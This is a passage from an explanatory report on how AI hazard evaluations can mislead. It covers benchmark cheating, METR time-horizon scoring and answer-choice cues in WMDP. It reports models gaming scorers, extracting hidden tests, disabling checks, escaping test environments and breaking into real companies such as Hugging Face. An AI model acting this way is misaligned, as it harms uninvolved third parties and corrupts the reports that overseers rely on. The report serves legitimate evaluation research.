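OpenAI also counted less dramatic shortcuts as successes in its 2024 results. With 12 attempts per task, o1-preview solved 2.5% of the professional-level contest tasks and o1-mini solved 3.9%. According to a footnote, most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One task, for example, was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. The public solution guides mention only the advanced technique.

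This makes the solution quite unlike GPT-4o's flood, even though both were easier than the intended route. Everyone in computer security knows about flooding, so an attacker learns nothing from a model that does it. But an attacker might well need a model to find a simple method that experts have overlooked.

### Tested models that reached real systems

The GPT-4o and o1-preview exploits had no effect outside the tests, and a sceptic could argue that the targets were unrealistically easy to exploit. But in 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real systems during testing.

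In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents involving seven test runs by four Claude models. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

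In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated third parties and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems.

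These outcomes are much stronger evidence for a harm claim than an outage on a practice server, because people were actually using the targeted systems. They also show that an evaluator's mistake, here an open internet connection, can reveal an ability that the planned task might not have. But the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

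It is harder to say how dependable the behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, but many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. Its simulations are more informative. In a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Harding and Sharadin's account requires this kind of repetition, although these figures measure how often the models took a harmful action, not how often they would succeed against a real target.

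Tests by organisations other than Anthropic have also affected outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. OpenAI confirms that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An evaluator who discarded those runs as cheating would also have discarded evidence of a break-in at a real company.

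## Which shortcuts work only inside the test

CAISI judges validity by the evaluator's intent, so Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. According to NIST's *Background* page, passing a task this way makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. It also threatens external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test.

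Hazard evaluators have little use for a fair ranking, but they need their results to hold outside the test (external validity). The designer's intent is only a rough guide to whether they will. A more direct test is whether the shortcut transfers, meaning that it would also work in the situation the threat model describes.

### Cheating in CAISI's logs

CAISI divides cheating into grader gaming, where it put GPT-4o's flood, and solution contamination. Solution contamination means solving a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. Only the definition of solution contamination depends on whether the shortcut would work outside the test.

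CAISI had a language model search its old evaluation logs to see how often each happens, and people then checked every successful case. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, agents found write-ups that contestants or organisers had posted online after the original competitions. GPT-5 solved tasks this way three times and o3 once. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin that contest's flags, and submitted the match.

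CAISI also searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real past bugs in open-source software. The scorer runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once. In two tasks, o3 looked up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. In five others, o4-mini passed the tests without a real fix. One of these bugs made an assertion fail, which is a line that stops the program if something is wrong. The bug report suggested removing some duplicate entries, but o4-mini disabled the assertion instead.

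These cases make up 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and about 0.3% of its SWE-bench logs, and Hamin and Edelman describe the figures as lower bounds. Stein, Brown and colleagues later audited Cybench runs in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* and found 16 cases of cheating among 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. They say this is about four times as high as earlier estimates, although CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, including failed ones.

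Models tried shortcuts much more often than they succeeded with them. Every model CAISI checked guessed at a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, several models edited their own copy of the target's code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the actual target.

### What the shortcuts correspond to in the world

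Whether a shortcut works outside the test can depend on the threat model. The answer may differ between a criminal attacking a small hospital with outdated software and an AI agent looking for unknown flaws in a well-defended bank's systems.

| Shortcut in the test | Attack on the hospital | Search for new flaws at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a leaked file | No counterpart | No counterpart |
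| Hard-coding a result or disabling a check | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Following a published write-up | Transfers | No write-up exists |
| Reading the fix in a later version of the code | Transfers until the hospital updates | No fix exists |
| Attacking systems around the target | Often transfers | Transfers if those systems were well defended |

CAISI found that agents could read a Cybench flag in a configuration file. The flag was there only because a test needs a stored answer, and a hospital's server has nothing like it. Searching configuration files for secrets can also work outside the test, because real administrators leave passwords in exposed files. An evaluator can therefore discount the copied flag and still note that the model knew where to look.

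Disabling an assertion achieves nothing outside the test, because a developer who accepted o4-mini's patch would still have the bug. The same is true of fake attacks. Stein and colleagues describe an agent on BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that could not load the vulnerable software because a package was missing. The agent instead wrote a short script that attacked itself and created the file the checker required. The checker recorded a working exploit, although the agent had not attacked the vulnerable software.

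Published write-ups are harder to classify because they contain both an answer and a method. GPT-5 copied the answer, which would not work against a real hospital because no write-up contains its patient records. But write-ups for real flaws often include working attack code, and a criminal attacking outdated software would sensibly start by searching for it. A model that can find, adapt and run such code has an ability that matters in the hospital case. That ability may not help against the bank, where the task is to find a flaw that nobody has described.

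Looking up later code also works outside the test for some tasks but not others. o3's method is useless to a developer facing a new bug, because nobody has written the fix yet. But attackers often compare a program before and after a security update to find out what was fixed, then attack organisations that have not installed the update.

CAISI's own rules exclude a shortcut that would also work outside the test. Its revised CVE-Bench prompt lets agents download the target's source code but forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. This makes sense if CAISI wants to know whether an agent can develop an exploit by itself. But a test of what the hospital's attacker could do would leave out the obvious first step if it forbade these searches. CAISI acknowledges that overly restrictive rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting and that full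 internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition.

OpenAI's safety framework covers both kinds of threat. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a "Critical" model must be able to find and exploit zero-day flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Following a write-up is no evidence of a Critical capability. It could be weak evidence for the part of High that concerns intrusions, because real intruders use known exploits wherever they work.

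Attacks on the systems around the target are the shortcuts most likely to work outside the test. Evaluators build the target for the exercise, but the surrounding networks and servers often run the same software companies use. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that such attacks are a common form of cheating in the institute's cyber tests, along with searching for solutions online and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model in that analysis tried to cheat in some runs.

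In one of these runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on a service on the open internet, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Because the attempt failed, it is better evidence of what the model will try than of what it can do. Even a successful attack may not work elsewhere if it relied on a weakness specific to the test, as may have been true of the misconfigured controls that o1-preview found.

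### Protocol validity

Some tests credit a model with an ability it has not used. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposed two conditions for tests of agents. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity requires that the scorer's result correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of one set of airline customer-service tasks. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

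*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition called protocol validity, under which a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test required that capability. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the files an agent can read, the tools it can use, the feedback it gets and the checks on its answer. Ordinary actions such as searching the web or reusing a stored result can make a score invalid without breaking any rule.

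They break a validity failure into three steps:

1. **Expose:** the protocol makes available some information or control that allows a shortcut.
2. **Exploit:** the agent uses it to get or improve its score.
3. **Mislead:** the score overstates the agent's performance on the intended capability.

Exposed answers, exploits and misleading scores do not always occur together. In one programming task, the agent had to write a fast method for combining two database tables. The expected number of matches and a checksum of the correct output were in a folder it could read, so it could have returned them directly. It wrote a genuine program instead, and Shao and colleagues record an exposure but no exploit. In a task from the WildClawBench benchmark, an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise, then stopped without submitting anything. It received full marks, so the score was misleading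 even though the agent had not exploited anything.

To measure the effect on a score, Shao and colleagues define what they call the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the agent's score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without the shortcut. Evaluators can obtain S_intended by repairing the test and rerunning it, or by comparing the run with honest attempts. Without a reasonable comparison, they can still report the shortcut but cannot calculate G.

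### The audit

Shao and colleagues applied this scheme to 2,385 traces (records of runs) from 15 agent benchmarks. A language model judged the traces, and for each suspicious event it had to cite evidence that the protocol exposed something, that the agent used it and that the scorer gave credit for the result. On 53 traces that people had also labelled, the model found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Its counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

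The highest rate was on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of research tasks, where the judge flagged 331 of 494 passing runs, or 67%. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper the task was based on and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, the rate was 24 of 36, but this counts tasks where a shortcut was available, and in several of them the agent worked honestly. No other benchmark had a rate above 22%, and five had no positive cases.

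These rates say little about how common shortcuts are in general. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Shao and colleagues had selected traces that already looked suspicious. The scores are more informative about how much a shortcut can matter when an agent does use one. Five cases had a usable comparison:

| Case | How the agent got its score | S_exploit | S_intended | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
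| Chapter summary | The scorer gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Program synthesis | It moved forbidden code into a folder that the anti-cheating check skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
| Fluid dynamics | It worked out the hidden answers from the scorer's feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | It used the order in which the data listed the variables | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
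| Frontier Science | It copied from the source paper | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

The program-synthesis and fluid-dynamics cases come from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its developers found both cases while building the tasks, and revised or excluded the affected tasks. In the fluid-dynamics task, the scorer reported the size of the agent's error on each hidden case. The agent treated these errors as equations and solved for the answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers, with no model of the fluid.

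The five gaps do not all measure quite the same thing. For the two *EdgeBench* cases, S_intended is the score of the best honest submission the developers had seen. For Frontier Science, one score is the average for runs that closely matched the source paper and the other is the average for runs that didn't, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap. Shao and colleagues do not treat the five gaps as estimates of how much scores on whole benchmarks are inflated.

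### A worked example

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables influence which others. For example, daily records might show that rainfall and umbrella sales rise together, but that correlation alone doesn't show which causes the other. Finding the direction of each link is a large part of the difficulty, and it was part of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

The program that generated the test data always listed causes before their effects. The agent assumed this and, for each variable, considered only earlier variables as possible causes. If rainfall is listed first, umbrella sales second and delays third, the agent rules out umbrella sales as a cause of rainfall. It then only has to decide which links exist, and it can do that with ordinary regression.

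Knowing the order of the variables removes much of the problem. Three variables can be connected in 25 ways if no variable may cause itself, directly or through others. With the order fixed, there are only three possible links, each present or absent, which leaves 2³ = 8 ways. The reduction is far greater with more variables.

The agent's score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 in one turn, so G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. On this measure, nearly all of the final score came from the shortcut. The code looked normal, since researchers often build assumptions about order into such programs. A reader would have to know how the test generated its data to see the problem.

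Shao and colleagues built this case as a probe, on a benchmark where their audit of ordinary runs had found no shortcuts. The probe shows that the loophole would have a large effect, but not that agents often find it. The remedy is to shuffle the variables before the agent sees them.

Assuming that a dataset's columns appear in causal order would rarely work outside the test. Columns in a hospital's records or an economist's survey follow no such order, so a program that relied on it would mistake many effects for causes. The assumption is legitimate when the order reflects time, such as a treatment followed by an outcome, and a good analyst would use it then.

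### What a large gap can hide

G measures how far a score departs from what the designer intended, but it doesn't measure what the shortcut could do outside the test. The largest of the five gaps comes from an empty submission, which demonstrates no ability, while the smallest comes from copying from a published paper, which anyone doing research outside the test can also do. If the threat model is a person who needs help to find and follow a published method, the Frontier Science runs may be quite good evidence that a model could provide that help.

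The program-synthesis case is less obvious. The agent noticed that a security check exempted one folder and put its forbidden code there, which is almost no evidence that it can synthesise programs. But intruders also hide malicious software in folders that antivirus programs skip. The designers of a programming benchmark had no reason to look for that ability, so it appears in the gap of 0.859 only as inflation.

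The attack on Hugging Face is a much more serious example. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, which asks models to write demonstration exploits for known flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had no direct internet access. The models found and used a previously unknown flaw in commercial software to get out of the test environment, moved through OpenAI's research network, and took the test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

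In CAISI's terms, this was solution contamination. If the stolen solutions earned full marks, G would be 1 minus the score the models could have earned honestly. G would be the same if someone had left the solutions in the agents' working folder. In both cases the solutions are useless outside the test, but the method used to steal them had already worked on a real company.

The shortcut was also closer than the intended task to OpenAI's own definition of danger. ExploitGym uses known flaws, whereas OpenAI's definition of its High threshold includes unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI concluded that the advanced cyber capabilities seen in tests also apply in real-world settings. As in Anthropic's incidents, the models were running without the safeguards that block high-risk requests in released products.

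Shao and colleagues' method keeps some of the information that G discards. For each run, the judge also writes a line stating the intended capability and what the credited result actually measured. For Frontier Science, most of these lines describe a shift from deriving the answer independently to finding and copying the source. A hazard evaluator could check what was actually measured against the threat model, and would then find "breaking into a company's database" where G shows only an inflated score.

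## Answer-choice cues in tests of hazardous knowledge

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a letter, whereas an agent that breaks into a database leaves a log that evaluators can read to see which abilities it used. The model could have picked the right letter because it knew the subject, because the wording of the options gave the answer away, or by luck. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators have to change the test or the model.

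### WMDP

Of all hazard evaluations, multiple-choice tests are the most like GLUE. The widely used Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team first drew up threat models, such as the stages of developing a biological weapon. Academics and consultants then wrote four-option questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of truly dangerous knowledge. At least two experts checked every question, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, reports that the current version has 3,668: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology (the part called WMDP-Bio) and 408 on chemistry.

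Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't think a high score shows that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon.

They also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the withheld ones. But both sets came from the same writing process, so the withheld questions may well contain the same accidental cues.

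Developers still rely on multiple-choice tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the risks of a Meta coding model, includes a 300-question test of knowledge that would support laboratory work with biological agents.

### Cues in the options

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found 46%, perhaps because they measured length differently. Correct options probably tend to be longer because they need enough detail to be clearly correct.

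Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually correct. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, tended to choose them regardless of the other options. It even chose "All of the above" when Farrell and colleagues moved it to the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

Gemma-2b-it scored 44.0% on WMDP-Bio, hardly more than it would have got by always choosing the longest option. To find the questions it answered from knowledge, Farrell and colleagues asked each one with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly in every order.

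Requiring a correct answer in all 24 orders of the options rules out lucky guesses and a preference for a particular letter, but a model could still pick the longest option every time. When the researchers left out the question and showed only the options, the model chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions.

Testing a model with the answer options in only one order can also underestimate what it knows. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They asked each question four times, rotating the options by one place each time. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it gave different answers to 10.6% of the biology questions and 37.4% of the cybersecurity ones. About a quarter of these changes were ordinary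 variation between runs. On cybersecurity questions, the model also tended to pick the first option when it was unsure. Averaging its probabilities over the four orders raised its cybersecurity score from 63.3% to 67.1%.

Cues also make it harder to judge whether unlearning has worked. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed facts from a model and then retrained it on different facts to see whether the removed ones would come back. Accuracy recovered on 21 of the 28 cybersecurity questions they examined closely. The right answer was the longest in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with one of the other seven (14%). They suspect that some of the recovery was guessing, although 28 questions are too few to be sure.

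A very low score after unlearning is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues' method cut one model's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, well below the score from always choosing the longest option, so the model had evidently stopped using even that cue. When Farrell and colleagues applied an unlearning method from the same team to gemma-2b-it, the model answered "A" to 62% of the questions. Such a model may no longer be responding to the content of the questions. However, when Li and colleagues looked for the right answers in their models' internal activity, they did only slightly better than chance.

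### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by never teaching their models the biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They used unfiltered text for one model. For the others, they compiled 6,178 terms from papers related to WMDP-Bio and flagged every document that contained at least two of them.

The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same until the final stage of training, which used about a tenth of the training text. In that stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept many of them, so the weak filter removed only about 5%. The weakly filtered model was therefore trained on more general science text in the final stage than the strongly filtered model.

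Before comparing the models, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove WMDP questions that a model could answer by guessing from the options. They showed three other models the four options without the question, much as earlier researchers had tested inference datasets with the hypothesis alone. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

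All three models correctly answered the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the total. Three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as exploitable by shortcuts and removed them. They call the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

They then gave their own models the full questions, including the answer options, and reported the scores for both groups. The "Lost" columns, calculated from these scores, show how much of the unfiltered model's score above chance each filter removed.

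| Training text | Removed questions (405) | Lost | Kept questions (868) | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | – | 43.20% | – |
| Strong filter | 49.14% | 50% | 34.68% | 47% |
| Weak filter | 56.79% | 34% | 33.87% | 51% |

O'Brien and colleagues take the gap between the two groups as confirmation that the original test is full of exploitable patterns. The filtered models' scores partly support this. These models had seen little of the relevant biology, yet they got about half of the removed questions right and only about a third of the kept ones.

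But the strong filter, which took biology out of the training text, lowered the score on the removed questions by 24.2 points, compared with 8.5 points on the kept questions. If the removed questions measured only skill at spotting patterns, the filter should hardly have affected that score.

Comparing these falls directly would exaggerate the difference, because the unfiltered model had further to fall on the removed questions. A fairer measure is the share of the score above chance that the filter took away:

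share lost = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25)

This gives 24.19 / 48.33, or 50%, for the removed questions and 8.52 / 18.20, or 47%, for the kept questions. By this measure, the questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed as guessable tracked the missing biology about as well as the ones they kept.

The strongly filtered model got 98 fewer of the removed questions right than the unfiltered model did, and 74 fewer of the kept ones. The removed questions made up less than a third of the test but accounted for more than half of the drop in correct answers, and an evaluator who used only the robust version would not have seen that part.

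The calculation probably understates how much the removed questions depend on knowledge. It assumes that a model with no knowledge of biology would score 25%, but such a model could score higher by choosing the longest option. If it could score 42% on these questions from cues alone, the strong filter would have removed about 77% of the remaining score.

However, the filtered models probably had some relevant knowledge, so cues don't explain all of their remaining score. *SHRED* (2026), another paper on unlearning, notes that the texts released with WMDP do not cover every concept in the test. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of terms from those texts, so their filter may have missed some relevant documents.

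The weak filter cut the score above chance by 51% on the kept questions but by only 34% on the removed ones. The two filtered models differed by seven correct answers on the kept questions, which could easily be chance. They differed by 31 on the removed questions, which is harder to attribute to chance, although each row of the table describes a single trained model. The near-equal losses under the strong filter may therefore be partly a coincidence. Still, a 34% loss is far more than one would expect if the removed questions measured only pattern-spotting.

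One plausible reason for the difference is that the weakly filtered model was trained on more science. More training on general biology could let a model identify which option sounds like a sensible finding, or what the options have in common, even if it hadn't learned the specific facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also scored each possible answer separately, by how likely the model was to write it after the question, so that the model could not compare options. They used 1,076 questions that make sense without the options shown together, leaving out any with "All of the above". The filtered models scored at about chance. In another check, they trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the kept questions, so the filtered model had not done badly merely because it was unused to the format.

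In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology texts to make them false, then trained filtered models on them. They expected test scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They speculate that the texts familiarised the models with the language of biology, which helped them exploit cues in the answer choices. If so, the models got more answers right without learning anything true about the subject.

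### Inferring the missing question

A model that cannot see the question can still use knowledge to choose an answer, because the options contain information. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which the options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other items are hard to dispose of safely, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. Both routes lead to the same answer, but only the second requires some knowledge of the subject.

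Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to find out which route models take. They gave four models the options alone from three general tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat the rule of always choosing the most common answer letter. The researchers then tested three explanations:

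- **Memorised answers.** They showed the question with blank options, with no options or with four identical ones, so that only a model that had memorised the answer key could do well. The models scored at about the level of the simple rule.
- **Cues in single options.** They asked the models to judge each option by itself. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options.
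- **Inferring the question.** They had each model write the question it thought was missing and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. Giving the model an unrelated question instead lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases.

Balepur and colleagues also read some of the questions that LLaMA-2 70B had written for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had written an answerable question and chosen the right option, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. When it chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the model's success, but the researchers say it cannot explain all of it.

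Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives a more direct, though imperfect, view of how they choose answers. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models and read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options. Some models used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the messiest. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

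A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers ran three checks on this, including whether the models mentioned planted cues, and they treat the reasoning as tentative evidence.

*BenchMarker* turns the same idea into an automatic check. Three leading models try to answer each item from the options alone, then guess the question. The tool flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but the tool flagged only 6%. The best model judge agreed with human judgements on 82% of items.

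WMDP was not among the 12 tests that Balepur and colleagues audited this way. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that their three models could answer from the options, which corresponds to the 83%, not the 6%. *BenchMarker* might have flagged far fewer of the 405, which would fit the large effect of removing biology from the training text.

### When a pass without the question is empty

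*BenchMarker*'s rule suits general tests better than hazard evaluations, because a wrong guess at the question does not show that the model lacked knowledge. If three of the four options make false claims about how a virus spreads, a model that can identify them as false can choose the fourth without being able to guess the question. The tool would flag this item, even though the model used knowledge of the virus to answer it.

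A model that correctly guesses a question from its answer choices may be remembering the item rather than inferring the question. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of their TruthfulQA sample online. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so any model trained on later text may have seen its questions too.

A better criterion is whether a model that knew nothing about the subject would have passed in the same way. Passing by choosing the longest option, "All of the above" or the odd one out doesn't show knowledge of the subject, because a model without any could do the same. A pass does show knowledge if the model relied on facts about the subject, whether to infer the question or to rule out false options.

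Evaluators can test whether a model relies on a cue by changing the cue and keeping the facts the same. In one ARC question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, a model that saw only the options chose the car engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model no longer chose the right answer. For WMDP, evaluators could shorten the right answers or lengthen the wrong ones. They could also compare a model with one trained without the relevant texts, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but few can afford to train a model for this.

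These checks measure how a model performs when it cannot see the question. A model that can pick the right option from a superficial cue in the answer choices may also know the answer, just as the inference models that Srikanth and Rudinger tested could often use a premise even though they could answer without it. The most direct way to find out whether a model knows the answer is to ask the question without options and have the model answer in its own words.

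The version without answer choices is also closer to the threat model. Someone who wants help with a weapon does not have a list of four answers that includes one confirmed by an expert. Sondej and Yang regard a model that can only recognise a harmful answer as much less dangerous than one that can recall it. A model that picks the right option by elimination has some relevant knowledge, but it may be unable to give an attacker the answer.

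## How to score a run that took a shortcut

When evaluators find a shortcut in the log of a run, they must either count the run as failed, count it as passed or discard it. In June 2026, this choice changed the estimate for one OpenAI model by a factor of more than 20.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models do long tasks on their own. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself works.

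METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
2. Have the model attempt each task six times.
3. Search the runs for shortcuts, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and settle their scores.
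4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the human time.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is its time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

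| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Passed | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

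The estimates are so far apart because METR's suite had very few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) says in a March note on its statistical methods that none takes more than 30 hours. A 270-hour horizon is therefore a projection to tasks at least nine times as long as any the model attempted.

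Such projections grow quickly under the formula. If β is 0.6, which roughly fits METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model whose curve predicts 50% success on 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon rises to 66 hours if the curve predicts 70% success on those tasks, and to 161 hours at 80%. With six runs per task, the five longest tasks have only 30 runs between them, so nine more passes would raise the success rate on them from 50% to 80%. The real curve also has to fit the shorter tasks, which limits how far those nine runs can move it.

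A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon a lot, even without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well, apparently by legitimate means.

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

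The scoring rule mattered less for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, puts the model's time horizon at 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours when exploits count as successes.

METR instead based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

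The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a trend can only suggest what a typical new model will be like, so evaluators who rely on it could miss a model far ahead of its predecessors, which is the kind a hazard evaluation most needs to catch. The benchmark scores are more specific to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only as reliable as the checks for shortcuts behind them.

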